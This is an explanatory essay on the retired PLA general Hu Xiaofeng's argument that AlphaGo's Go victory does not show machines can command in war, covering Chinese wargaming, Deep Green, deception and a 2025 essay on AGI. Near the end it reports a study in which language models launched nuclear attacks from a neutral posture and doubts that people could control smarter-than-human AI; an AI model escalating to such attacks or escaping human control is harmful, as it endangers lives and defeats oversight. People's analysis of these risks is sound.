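# Hu Xiaofeng on the limits of AI in war: complexity, uncertainty and human judgment

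## Who Hu Xiaofeng is and why a Go match mattered to the Chinese military

Hu Xiaofeng is a retired major general and a professor at China's National Defense University, the highest school of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese Communist Party's armed forces. He led the design of the PLA's large computer wargames, which Chinese officers use to practise commanding a war. In March 2016 a computer program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and several Chinese military writers saw the result as an early sign that machines would take over part of a commander's work. Hu also took the match seriously, but he argued that winning at Go does not show that a machine can command, because war is far more complex and uncertain than a board game and the enemy works to make it more so.

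The claim is more interesting coming from Hu than from a general who disliked computers, because by 2016 he had spent nearly twenty years trying to simulate war on them.

### A career in simulated war

The main English account of Hu's career is *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, which the China analyst Dean Cheng wrote for War on the Rocks in 2015, using Chinese news reports and military writings. Cheng rightly qualifies many of the details with "seems" or "apparently".

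Hu was among the first students to enter military higher education after China revived its national entrance examination. He enrolled at the National University of Defense Technology, in the department of systems engineering and mathematics associated with Qian Xuesen, the scientist often called the father of China's nuclear and space programmes. Systems engineering is the study of how to design and manage large systems with many interacting parts. Senior officers believed Chinese wargames would need it, so Hu came to their attention.

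In 1997 the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, reportedly ordered Hu's transfer to the National Defense University to take charge of computer wargaming. The PLA's early programs, such as "Joint 99" and "Red Star System", were unpopular. Cheng quotes a Chinese assessment that "Leaders don't trust it", which added that staff offices did not know the software and units did not want it. This was partly because programmers and officers coordinated badly, which made the programs clunky. Staff colleges and regional headquarters also ran their own wargaming centres and duplicated one another's work. Earlier games, whether or not they used computers, had also tended to follow a script or be decided by somebody's opinion of who ought to win.

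To improve the war games, Hu's team visited several military regions, interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. In 1999 the PLA merged its scattered laboratories into one structure, based at the university, with Hu as chief designer. The first product, in the early 2000s, was "Whetstone", a series of programs for training commanders at the campaign level, which lies between the single battle and the strategy of the whole war. "Absolute Victory" followed, a strategic series that covered economics and politics as well as fighting. In 2007 Hu began to design a system that would link the two levels. The newer games also addressed the old complaint about arbitrary results by letting players see the algorithms behind a figure such as a high casualty count.

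In *US–China Technology Competition and Dual-Use Technology* (2023), the Taiwanese analyst Hsieh Pei-hsueh gives firmer dates for the later system. According to Hsieh, the university received the order for a large computer wargame in 2007, reportedly finished a prototype at the end of 2010 and first tried it in June 2011, in an exercise of the Jinan Military Region. China announced the finished system in 2014. Hsieh treats 2007 as the PLA's first real step into wargaming, which is hard to reconcile with Cheng's account of Whetstone. Both accounts could be right if Whetstone was a simpler set of training models and the later system was the first full wargame, but neither Cheng nor Hsieh says whether this was the case.

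### What a wargame does for an army without a war

A wargame is a rule-based simulation in which people or programs play opposing commanders. Prussian officers developed its modern form in the early nineteenth century, using a map, pieces, dice and tables for working out losses. In a computer wargame, the players give orders, the software calculates the movements and the fighting, and the players respond to the results with new orders until one side has won.

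Hsieh divides computer wargames into those for training and those for analysis. In training games, a person is in charge of every decision, and the arithmetic can be fairly crude. Many use Lanchester's laws, equations in which each side's rate of loss depends on the other's strength, so the same forces in the same conditions always suffer the same losses. Analysis games add chance and run the same battle many times, so that plans can be compared by their average result and by how widely the results vary. Hsieh classes the university's system as a training game, but this is an inference because very little about it is public.

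The PLA has a particular need for such games because China has not been at war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979, as the American analyst Elsa Kania pointed out in *Learning Without Fighting* (China Brief, 2019). Chinese leaders worry about what they call "peace disease", and peacekeeping and anti-piracy patrols teach officers little about fighting a strong enemy. Hsieh adds that shortly before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its forces ran a large computer wargame in Qatar, and the invasion then went much as the game had. Taiwan brought in an American wargame for its annual exercise the same year. American export controls kept China from getting such systems, so the PLA had to build its own.

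Hu's games are designed above all to reproduce the fog of war, or a commander's uncertainty about the enemy, friendly forces and the surroundings. An exercise on an open map has none of this uncertainty because every piece is in view. A computer can restore it by keeping track of every unit but withholding part of the picture from each player. The situation also keeps changing while the player thinks, so waiting for better information carries a risk. Cheng found both elements, missing information and time pressure, in PLA writings about the purpose of the games. The chief of staff of a group army, one of the PLA's large ground formations, told the Chinese press that the fog in the games had thoroughly changed how commanders and their staffs think. Such praise in an official newspaper proves little about the training, but it does show what the designers were trying to achieve.

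Games are a difficult substitute for experience because somebody has to know what war is like to write the rules. The problem is worse when the games are used to train AI. Hsieh notes that the United States can draw on data from real operations, while China relies on public wargaming contests, where the scenarios may contain plain mistakes. In one published Chinese simulation of a missile attack on American aircraft carriers, the assumptions were so unfavourable to the Americans that Hsieh thought the result depended on them. The PLA still lacks combat data, and *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (Chang, 2026), an article in Taiwan's navy journal, puts this first among the limits on the PLA's AI wargames.

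Even so, the PLA began large-scale wargaming trials across the whole force in 2025, according to CCTV News' *From Handmade to Intelligent* (2025), a state television report. That December, 20 units and military schools showed their games at a meeting in Xuchang, in central China. These included dozens of systems built on the principle of "one war, one game", meaning a separate set of rules for each conflict, under a common standard. The report lists a "strategic-campaign wargame system" among those that now include AI opponents, a name that fits the project Hu began in 2007.

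### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 361 points, each trying to surround more territory. The rules are short, but there are so many possible games that no computer can search them all. Google DeepMind therefore built AlphaGo to combine learned judgment with search. Tian Yuandong, a Facebook researcher who had written a rival Go program called DarkForest, analyzed the design soon after the match. The steps below follow his *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016).

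1. A "policy network", a neural network that had learned from the games of strong human players, looks at the position and gives every point on the board a score. Its favourite move was the one the human expert had played 57% of the time.
2. A look-ahead search follows the promising moves, the likely replies, the replies to those, and so on. At first it relies on the network's scores. The more often it has explored a move, the more it relies on how often that move led to a win.
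3. At the end of each line of play the program estimates who is winning, in two ways. A "value network" scores the position directly. Separately, a much faster and cruder move-picker plays the game out to the finish. The estimate is the average of the two, V = ½v + ½z, where v is the network's score and z the result of the quick playout.
4. AlphaGo plays the move that comes out of the search best.

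DeepMind trained the value network on positions from 30 million games that AlphaGo played against itself, using only one position from each game. Positions from the same game look alike and share a result, so a network trained on many of them would memorise games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Combining the two estimates in step 3 also made AlphaGo stronger. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the single-machine version had a rating of 2,890 points with both the value network and quick playouts, 2,416 with quick playouts alone, and 2,177 with the value network alone.

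AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game match from 9 to 15 March 2016 (dates from *AlphaGo Emerges from Seclusion*, Science and Technology Review, 2017). Many people had expected a program to need another ten to thirty years to reach the level of human professionals.

Lee won only the fourth game, and his 78th move decided it. The move was so unusual that DarkForest's policy network ranked it 31st among the possible moves. For more than ten moves afterwards, AlphaGo still estimated that it was far ahead. Tian, an outsider to the AlphaGo project, suspected that AlphaGo's search had spent too little time on a move that its policy network rated as unlikely, and that its value network then misjudged the position.

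### From the Go board to "intelligentized" warfare

The PLA usually studies other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) observed in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that this time it studied a game. Senior officers held seminars on the match, including a 2016 workshop on AlphaGo and command. The match interested them partly because AlphaGo had found tactics that no human player had anticipated. It was easy for officers who train on wargames to imagine that a program able to out-plan a Go champion might also out-plan a general. AlphaGo's success was also awkward for Beijing. When the program beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017, censors forbade websites to show the games live.

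Since the 1990s the PLA had been working towards "informatized" warfare, in which information technology supports everything an army does. It already had a name for the next stage, "intelligentized" warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), in which AI would be as basic to fighting as computers and networks were before. A large part of the idea is intelligentized command, in which AI helps to read the situation, drafts and compares plans, and sometimes decides.

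In July 2017, less than eighteen months after the match, the Chinese government's national plan for AI called for using the technology to support command decisions and wargaming. That October, Xi Jinping, the head of both the Party and the armed forces, told the Party's 19th Congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". According to China Brief, the term became a guiding concept for the whole force with that sentence. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) writes that the PLA still sees AI in command as its chance to challenge the military lead of the United States and its allies.

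Hu doubted that AlphaGo's win carried over to war, but he was already testing the same kind of tool on wargames, the best imitation of war he had. On 30 June 2016, less than four months after Lee's defeat, a journal received a paper from Hu and four colleagues at the university. They had applied deep learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo's networks, to data from the university's own wargame exercises. Their networks were a first attempt at assessing threats and judging which side was in the better position.

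### The texts by Hu

Hu has written more than ten books, but his argument about AI and command appears in a few short texts, all co-written. For the last text in the list, this report relies on a complete English translation. For the two papers on Deep Green it relies on citations and other writers' accounts, and for the rest on published abstracts.

- **2016:** Hu and Rong Ming, a colleague at the university, on what the PLA could learn from Deep Green, an American military programme for software to help commanders plan. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Command and Control*.
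- **2016:** Hu, Guo Shengming and He Xiaoyuan, on the lessons of Deep Green and AlphaGo for command systems.
- **2016:** Hu and Luo (2016), in *Wargaming*, on wargames as a way to manage complex systems.
- **December 2016:** Guo, He and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system*, the deep-learning paper described above, with Hu as third author.
- **September 2021:** Hu and Qi (2021), in *Intelligent Wargaming System*, on how to rebuild wargames around models of cognition.
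- **21 January 2025:** Rong Ming and Hu, "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the newspaper's introduction describes as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

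## Why war is harder than Go: complexity, uncertainty and an opponent who deceives

Hu made his argument about AlphaGo in the 2016 paper with Guo Shengming and He Xiaoyuan, and returned to the subject in a 2017 article on AlphaGo and wargaming. The steps below reconstruct the argument from Hu's other writings and other authors' accounts, and do not quote the 2016 paper.

1. AlphaGo mastered a game with fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, and it could practise on millions of games.
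2. War is more complex. Many parts interact, nobody takes turns, the rules can change, and the sides may not agree on what counts as winning.
3. War is more uncertain. Commanders see only part of what is happening, and they do not fully know what the enemy can do or wants.
4. In war the opponent makes all this worse on purpose, by hiding, deceiving and finding new ways to fight.
5. Success at one task is good evidence about another only if the two share the features that made the success possible.

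So AlphaGo's victory does not show that a machine can command in war.

Hu argues only that a Go match is not good evidence that a machine could command in war. He leaves open whether one could. Programs for poker and the computer game StarCraft have shown that machines can cope with some hidden information, but his argument does not depend on denying this.

Hu still thought the match was relevant to war. According to *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Hu and two co-authors wrote in the 2017 article that the hard part of a wargame is imitating how people think, and saw AlphaGo's methods as a new opportunity.

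### Many moving parts and no agreed score

A complex system is one whose parts affect each other so strongly that nobody can predict the whole by studying the parts one at a time. Go is somewhat complex in this sense, because a stone may matter fifty moves after a player places it. But the stone stays where it is, capture follows a single rule, and the players take turns. In war, the loss of a bridge can delay fuel, which strands the tanks, which leaves the infantry without cover, all while both commanders are still deciding how to respond.

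Even a wargame, which is far simpler than a war, is more complex than Go. Yin and colleagues put the average number of decisions in a game of Go at 150, compared with thousands in a wargame. The units in a wargame also act at different times, because some actions take longer than others. This complicates machine learning, because the training method has to work out how much each unit contributed to a team's win, and the usual methods assume that all units act at the same moment.

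A deeper problem is that war has no agreed score. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from finished games, each with a known winner. Wars do not provide such clear results. A commander may take a town but lose the troops needed to take the next one, and historians may still disagree decades later about whether it was worth it. The designer of a wargame has to decide what counts as winning and write it into a scoring rule, so a program that wins the wargame has won only by that rule.

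### Why the size of a game settles little

People often express the difficulty of a game as a number. Yin and colleagues give the size of the "state space", the number of positions that can arise, as 10⁴⁷ for chess, 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁰ for two-player no-limit poker. The figure for Go is too high, because each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, or about 10¹⁷².

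The larger figure must count whole games, because roughly 250 legal moves at each of 150 turns give 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible games. The chess figure counts positions, so comparing it with 10³⁶⁰ greatly exaggerates the gap. Counts of whole games are also unreliable, because they depend on the assumed length of a game. *Where does AlphaGo go?* (2016), a popular article about the match, gives 10¹⁰⁰ games for chess and 10⁷⁰⁰ for Go.

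Size did matter to Go programmers. Chess programs look ahead through the tree of possible moves and skip branches they can already tell are worse than an alternative. Go has so many branches at every level that such a search cannot get deep, as the Taiwanese magazine *Shuli Renwen* explained after the match.

Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. A game in which two players each name a whole number up to 10¹⁰⁰, and the higher number wins, has vastly more possible plays than chess has positions, yet a child can play it perfectly. Poker has a smaller number than Go on the list above, but AlphaGo's method would not have solved it, because a poker player does not know which position the game is in. War certainly has more possibilities than Go, but Hu's argument would be weak if it rested only on that, since AlphaGo had just won at a game too big to search exhaustively.

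### Hidden facts and unknown rules

War involves two kinds of uncertainty. Under *imperfect information*, the players know the rules and aims of the game, but some of its current state is hidden, as when a commander cannot see behind a hill. Under *incomplete information*, they do not fully know the rules, the options or what the opponent wants. For example, a commander may not know whether the enemy has a new missile, or whether the enemy wants the hill at all. AI's success at games is evidence mainly about how well it handles imperfect information.

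Game theorists measure imperfect information by the size of the "information set", the group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. In Go, the set always contains just one situation. In two-player poker, it contains about 1,000 on average, according to Yin and colleagues. For example, a player who holds two cards and sees five on the table faces 990 possible pairs in the opponent's hand. In a wargame, the rules about sight, cover and concealment determine what is hidden from each player.

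Hidden information changes how a player should choose a move. In Go, the position on the board is enough to determine the best move, but in poker the right bet with a strong hand depends on how the player would have bet with a weak one. If an opponent can tell the two apart, they will fold to the strong hand.

The program Libratus nevertheless beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker. It built on counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays an enormous number of hands against itself and, at each decision, calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative. It keeps a running total of this "regret" for each action and chooses actions with higher totals more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average play approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. The calculation produces bluffing without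 anyone programming it in. During a real match, Libratus also recalculated, in finer detail, the part of the game it had reached.

StarCraft is closer to war. Two players build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar also beat top professionals at this game. So machines can handle hidden information while making thousands of decisions under time pressure.

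But both games leave out much of what makes war hard. Poker players know which 52 cards are in the deck, and their chips show the exact score. StarCraft's designers keep the sides about equally strong, and a player who loses troops can build more. The rules stay fixed, so AlphaStar could practise as much as its hardware allowed. Yin and colleagues list 50,400 CPUs in addition to the specialised AI chips. Goodman and colleagues write in *AI and Wargaming* (2020) that machines can match or beat the best players "given enough data from human gameplay, or experience gained via simulations". The PLA does not have enough data from real wars and cannot fully trust simulations of them.

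Hu's argument holds up best on incomplete information. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi worked out a well-known way to reduce this to imperfect information, which is easier to handle. A player lists every type of opponent they might face, gives each a probability, and treats the opponent's type as one more hidden card. This works if the list is complete and the probabilities are sensible. Those conditions are easy to meet in poker-like games but harder in war, where the enemy may have a new missile that nobody put on the list.

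Hu still held a version of this view in 2025. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), he and Rong grant that human-level AI could prevent a great deal of miscalculation, but deny that it could remove all uncertainty, which they regard as one of war's defining characteristics. They also expect such AI to add uncertainty, which they call the "artificial intelligence fog", because it is opaque and unpredictable and nobody has experience of using it in war. It seems right that some uncertainty will remain, but this does little to show that people should command instead, because a machine with incomplete information could still command better than a person with less.

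### What deception does to a good sensor

Unlike hidden cards, enemy troops move to avoid being found. An invented example, not Hu's, shows how much difference this makes.

An attack is equally likely to come from the north or the south. A sensor that gets the direction right 90% of the time reports "north". If the enemy is not trying to fool anyone, there is a 90% chance that the attack will come from the north.

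Now suppose that an enemy attacking from the south sometimes fakes the signs of a northern attack, with radio traffic and dummy vehicles for instance. The sensor cannot tell fake signs from real ones, so it reports "north" 90% of the time when it meets them. Let q be the chance of a "north" report when the attack is in fact coming from the south. Then, by Bayes' rule:

P(north, given the report "north") = 0.9 / (0.9 + q)

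| How often the southern attacker fakes | q | Chance that the attack is from the north |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.1 | 90% |
| Half the time | ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5 | 64% |
| Always | 0.9 | 50% |

In the last case the report is useless, because the commander already knew the odds were even. A better sensor would hardly help. One that never misread a sign would raise the middle figure only from 64% to 67%, and the last would stay at 50%.

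A machine can easily do this calculation, and Libratus solved a much harder version whenever an opponent might be bluffing. The hard part for the commander is finding the right value for q. A program trained on exercises in which nobody faked anything will have learned that q is 0.1 and will keep treating the report as 90% reliable. Even if the program learns the right value, the enemy may notice and change it.

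Games also pose some of these difficulties. Often, as in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats all the others, so a program that trains only against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind dealt with this in AlphaStar by training a league of programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. This prepares a program for opponents who adapt within the rules of StarCraft, but not for one who tampers with the information the program receives.

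In war, that sort of tampering is normal. A 2020 commentary in PLA Daily pointed out that armies routinely break into and damage each other's systems, and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data. It added that having many AI systems on one battlefield would make the environment more complicated and accidents more likely.

Chang says that PLA systems such as Prophet, a wargame program, can work out where concealed forces are from incomplete information. If that is right, Taiwan's navy will no longer be able to protect its ships just by hiding them. Chang proposes corrupting the data that the programs use and setting up decoys, which is a move from the first row of the table towards the last.

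Human generals face the same problem, however. The same calculation about the sensor applies to them, and dummy vehicles have fooled many of them. Deception is a good reason to doubt that Go resembles war, but the case for leaving the decision to people also requires evidence that people are harder to fool than machines. The Go match provides no evidence on whether they are.

### Programs that win wargames

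According to Hsieh's *From Chess to Warfighting* (2021), researchers moved on from Go to real-time strategy games because these most resembled wargames. Success in those games led both the United States and China to research AI for wargames themselves. In Hsieh's view, a program has to show that it can win a wargame before it can help a real commander.

Yin and colleagues compare the games on six features that make decisions hard for a program. The table leaves out their column for simple Atari video games.

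| Feature | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imperfect information | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Long series of decisions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in a circle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Units that must cooperate | no | no | yes | yes |
| Unequal sides | no | no | no | yes |
| Chance in every fight, with high stakes | no | no | no | yes |

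Go has two of the six features and a wargame has all of them, which supports Hu's point that the match was weak evidence. But StarCraft has four, and AlphaStar handled all four at once. Anyone who predicted in 2016 that hidden information or cooperation between units would prevent AI from playing such games well would have been wrong within a few years.

Wargames have two features that StarCraft lacks, unequal sides and dice, and both are obstacles to the usual training methods. In many scenarios one side has better reconnaissance and the other has more tanks. A program that learns by playing both sides may learn very little about playing the weaker one, because that side keeps losing. Dice also help to decide each attack, so the same order may destroy an enemy squad or do nothing, and lost units do not come back. This makes it hard to separate bad decisions from bad luck during training.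 Neither obstacle looks permanent. Programs were playing backgammon, which also uses dice, at close to champion level in the 1990s.

Chinese programs began beating people at wargames the year after Hu's paper. In September 2017, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented Prophet 1.0 at a forum at Hu's university. China Brief reports that the program beat human teams 7–1 with no human help, and top teams 3–1 that December. In April 2018, a program called Xiao Yi reportedly beat players from the Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University 6–2 in a contest run by China's main rocket academy.

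These are short series. If the two sides were equally good, the program would still win at least seven games out of eight about 3.5% of the time, at least six out of eight about 14% of the time, and at least three out of four about 31% of the time. So the 7–1 result is fairly strong evidence that Prophet was better than the teams it met that day, and the other two results are weaker evidence.

The wargames were also simple. China Brief describes the early contests as land battles, with plans to add sea, air and cyber operations later, and warns that moving from games to real battlefields would be hard because real combat is much more complex. Yin and colleagues, who work at the institute that built Prophet, acknowledge simplifications in later research. One team tested its learning program on a battle in which both sides had the same tanks and infantry vehicles, and another used an equal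 fight between two tanks. Such scenarios remove the inequality between sides that makes wargames difficult.

At the time of Yin and colleagues' 2023 survey, most Chinese wargame programs followed rules that their makers had based on how good human players play. Some had reached professional level in particular scenarios, but they adapted poorly to new ones. The institute's AlphaWar instead learned from human games and from playing itself. In 2020 it passed what Yin and colleagues call a Turing test against professional-level players, which suggests that it played like a person but doesn't show that it could beat one.

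Nothing in this record refutes Hu's conclusion about Go. Wargame software prevents players from breaking the rules, so a program can win without ever facing an enemy who breaks them.

Language models are a more interesting test, since they can read about a situation they were not trained on and propose what to do. Rong and Hu mention a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. The result is alarming as evidence of the models' judgment, but it does not measure how well they could fight, and models have improved enormously since. A better test of whether machines can command would be a wargame in which the rules and the enemy's aims change halfway through, without warning, to measure whether the people or the program recover first.

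## What machines can do in command and what Hu leaves to people

A commander does several different jobs, and a machine may do some of them well and others badly. Before attacking a bridge, for example, a headquarters has to detect the enemy units near it, understand what they are doing there, draft plans and forecast how each would turn out. The commander then decides on one and adjusts it once the fighting starts. Sorted into these six steps, the views that Hu and his co-authors published between 2016 and 2025 look like this:

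| Step | What machines can do | What limits them, or stays with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Analyse intelligence, with fewer mistakes than people once AI is advanced enough | The enemy can use AI to fake the picture |
| Understand | Learn from wargame data to assess threats and judge which side is ahead | Judging the situation is one of the two central difficulties in wargaming |
| Draft options | Stretch a commander's "tactical imagination" | The machine must follow human values |
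| Forecast | Play plans out in a wargame | Some uncertainty always remains |
| Decide | Support decisions | People cannot hand over all ethical, political and command questions |
| Adjust | React much faster than people | Whether a machine may fire without approval is an open question |

Detection suits machines because people can usually check the answer, for example by flying a drone over a reported tank. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* relays a South China Morning Post story about an AI aid for simulated amphibious landings. The aid identified relevant information with over 90% accuracy and reached decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders, but neither figure measures how good the decisions were. If "faster" means more decisions per hour, each one took about 30% less time.

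Drafting options is harder, and the right method depends on the problem. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for a computer to recommend a military plan. Traditional formulas are easy to follow but depend heavily on assumptions and expert judgment. They work best when the situation isn't changing and someone has already listed the candidate plans. Search methods are quick and can keep plans within limits such as fuel or time, but they handle uncertainty poorly.

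### Deep Green

Deep Green was an American attempt to help with nearly all six steps in one system. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sought proposals for it in 2007, and the name echoes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion ten years earlier. The intended users were Army and Marine Corps commanders and their staffs. It was supposed to work like this:

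1. The commander sketches a plan on a map and talks it through. The software recognises the drawing and the speech, then fills in the details. Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007) quotes this part from DARPA's announcement.
2. A simulation plays the plan forward against different things the enemy might do. Every choice by either side opens a new branch, so the result is a tree of possible futures.
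3. Once the operation begins, the system compares those futures with incoming reports. It raises the odds of the futures that fit and drops the ones that no longer do.
4. When events approach a branch where the commander will have to choose, or the plan stops working, the system gives a warning. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes it as prompting officers to decide at key times.

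The warning was meant to let the staff prepare options before they needed them. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* (2008), an account by a participant with a $5.9 million share of the work, adds that the system might call in more computing power if the situation were dire enough. It could have used a lot more, because even three choices for each side at each of five moments produce 9⁵, or 59,049, possible futures.

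Deep Green interested Chinese military engineers because it changed what a simulation was for. Zhou, Huang and Huang (2013), in *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control*, stressed that Deep Green put the simulation inside the command system and ran it during the operation. Hu's wargames trained commanders before a war, whereas Deep Green would have supported them during the fighting.

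An invented example shows how the third step works and where it can go wrong. An attacker wants to cross a river by the west bridge. The system has simulated three futures when a report arrives that enemy engineers are moving towards the bridge.

| Future | Odds before the report | Chance of seeing engineers there in this future | Odds after the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy defends the east bridge | 50% | 10% | 20% |
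| Enemy defends the west bridge | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| Enemy withdraws | 20% | 10% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The system now assigns the highest probability to a defended west bridge. If the attacker's reserve needs two hours to switch to the east bridge, the commander should get this forecast at least two hours before the crossing.

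The problem is the third column, which depends on why the engineers are there. They might be laying mines to defend the bridge, but a withdrawing army also sends engineers to blow up bridges behind it. If a withdrawal would also bring them there 60% of the time, the probability of a withdrawal after the report is 34%, not 8%. If nobody simulated the enemy's real plan, the probabilities of the three simulated plans will still add up to 100%, even though all three are wrong.

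### Situation understanding as the bottleneck

DARPA never turned Deep Green into the complete system it had described. In a 2016 paper, Hu and Rong drew a lesson from the programme about where software for operational decisions should go next. Hu's 2017 article with He Xiaoyuan and Tao Jiuyang on AlphaGo and wargaming suggests what such software lacks. The article is about wargames in general, so applying its diagnosis to Deep Green is an inference, though a natural one.

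A later summary of the article lists the difficulties as five phrases: turning the false into the true, the coarse into the fine, the dead into the living, the static into the moving, and nothing into something. Hu and his co-authors reduced these to two problems. One is judging and understanding the battlefield situation, and the other is deciding correctly what to do next. Understanding the situation is the problem to solve first, because a commander who misreads it will decide well only by luck.

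Situation understanding is judging what the observed facts mean, including what the enemy intends. A sensor may detect forty vehicles at a crossroads, but situation understanding requires judging whether they are an assault force, a reserve or a decoy.

This also makes it hard to train a machine for the task. Hu's group used wargame data in its 2016 deep-learning experiments. In a wargame the answers are easy to get, because the software records who won and an instructor can ask the players what they were trying to do. Real enemies don't reliably explain their intentions afterwards. A network can therefore learn what wargame players intend when they mass forty vehicles at a crossroads and still be wrong about what a real army intends.

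Progress in finding enemy forces is easy to mistake for progress in understanding the whole situation. Even if Prophet can find concealed forces, as Chang says, knowing that a missile battery is probably behind a certain hill doesn't settle whether it is there to fight or to be seen. Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, still list slow situation understanding among the faults of combat simulations, along with physical models that nobody can update. They propose a simulation that keeps correcting itself from live data. That would help speed up understanding, but would help much less in working out what the enemy intends.

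### Modelling how a commander thinks

By 2021, Hu had made the problem of understanding central to wargame design. Hu and Qi argue that future wargaming systems will be intelligent and that the most important feature of such a system is its model of cognition, meaning how people perceive, judge and decide.

Older wargames mostly did not need to model how commanders think. They calculated how fast a column moves or how many tanks survive an ambush, and the human players did the thinking. A wargame with simulated commanders has to model that thinking too. Each simulated commander needs its own picture of the battlefield, which may be wrong, and the software has to keep that picture separate from the true one. The commander also needs beliefs about what the enemy believes, or the simulation cannot represent a bluff.

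Checking such a model is even harder. An engineer can test a model of a tank's speed by driving the tank, but there is no similar test for a model of judgment, because two good commanders may handle the same situation differently and both be right.

Hu and Qi propose to upgrade the existing wargames, not to start again, and they sort the changes into four areas:

- **Models.** The system has to represent cognition as well as movement and fire.
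- **System design.** The software needs an overall framework into which models of cognition fit.
- **The "wargaming ecology".** This is the community around the software, including the people who play and build the games.
- **Testing.** Designers need ways to check whether an intelligent wargame behaves sensibly.

The third item may matter as much as the others, because a model of how people decide has to be built from many people's decisions. China has held a national wargaming contest since 2017, and CCTV News reported on the final of the ninth in December 2025. Such contests produce thousands of decisions, although many come from players with no command experience.

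The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's standard *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*, which took effect on 27 November 2025, sets out an overall architecture in layers. A common architecture makes it easier to add a model of a commander, but people still have to build a good model.

### The "AI commander"

In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at Hu's own college, the university's Joint Operations College, had built an AI commander and confined it to a laboratory. Chen writes in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that it holds supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the PLA. It imitates human commanders' experience, habits of thought and personality, including their flaws.

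The newspaper's account warrants some caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) accused the newspaper of completely misrepresenting another paper from the same Chinese journal, *Command Control & Simulation*, by reporting a military AI project that did not exist. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day after the newspaper's story.

A paper supports the core of Chen's report. In *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) describe a program that takes the commander's place in simulations of joint campaigns. The journal issue is dated February 2025, while Chen wrote of publication in May 2024, but the lead researcher, journal and subject match. The abstract presents a design with a thinking model, a behaviour model and a simulation model as a feasible solution, which is a much more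 modest claim than an AI that develops by fighting endless virtual wars.

Jia and colleagues based the design on the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which the psychologist Gary Klein and others developed by studying people such as fire commanders. Klein found that experienced people under time pressure rarely compare a list of options. They recognise the situation as a familiar kind, think of the response that usually works, and run through it in their heads. They act if it seems to work, and otherwise modify it or try the next one. AlphaGo, by contrast, searched through large numbers of moves and counted how they turned out.

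The practical reason for a virtual commander is that people are slow. If a simulated campaign takes human players a day, a thousand runs would take almost three years. If a program replaces the human commander, only computing power limits the number of runs.

The case challenges the limits Hu sets for AI less than the headline suggests. It does show that researchers at his college thought they could model a commander's cognition well enough for experiments. But a program that copies human flaws is meant to be a realistic stand-in, not necessarily a better commander than the people it copies. It also decides nothing outside the simulation, and a person still decides whether to use a plan that succeeds in repeated runs.

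### The 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would disrupt the concept of war far more than motor vehicles or computers did, rather than merely improve existing weapons. They concede that people once expected too much of cyberwarfare, but they think AGI is different because it would react faster than people, draw on more knowledge, and speed up science.

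Much of the essay is about danger. Better intelligence could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. If AGI favours the attacker, striking first may be the best defence. Because the technology spreads easily, Rong and Hu think it very likely that states lagging behind will deploy weapons before they are ready.

Rong and Hu also describe a dilemma about deterrence, which they leave unresolved. A state that refuses to let AGI fire weapons on its own gets much less deterrence from it, but allowing this gives machines that have no relation to humans power over human lives. They are also unsure whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves, and cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one.

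The essay considerably qualifies Hu's earlier position on what machines can do. In 2017 Hu treated understanding the situation and deciding well as the two hard problems. In 2025 he and Rong accept that AGI makes fewer mistakes than people at the practical, operational level, and that it may one day surpass them. They still hold that war will always be uncertain and that people should stay in control, but their reason for keeping people in control now has much less to do with whether machines can understand a battlefield.

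### Inability and responsibility

Hu leaves decisions to people partly because machines cannot do the work, and partly because some decisions belong to people no matter how good the machines are.

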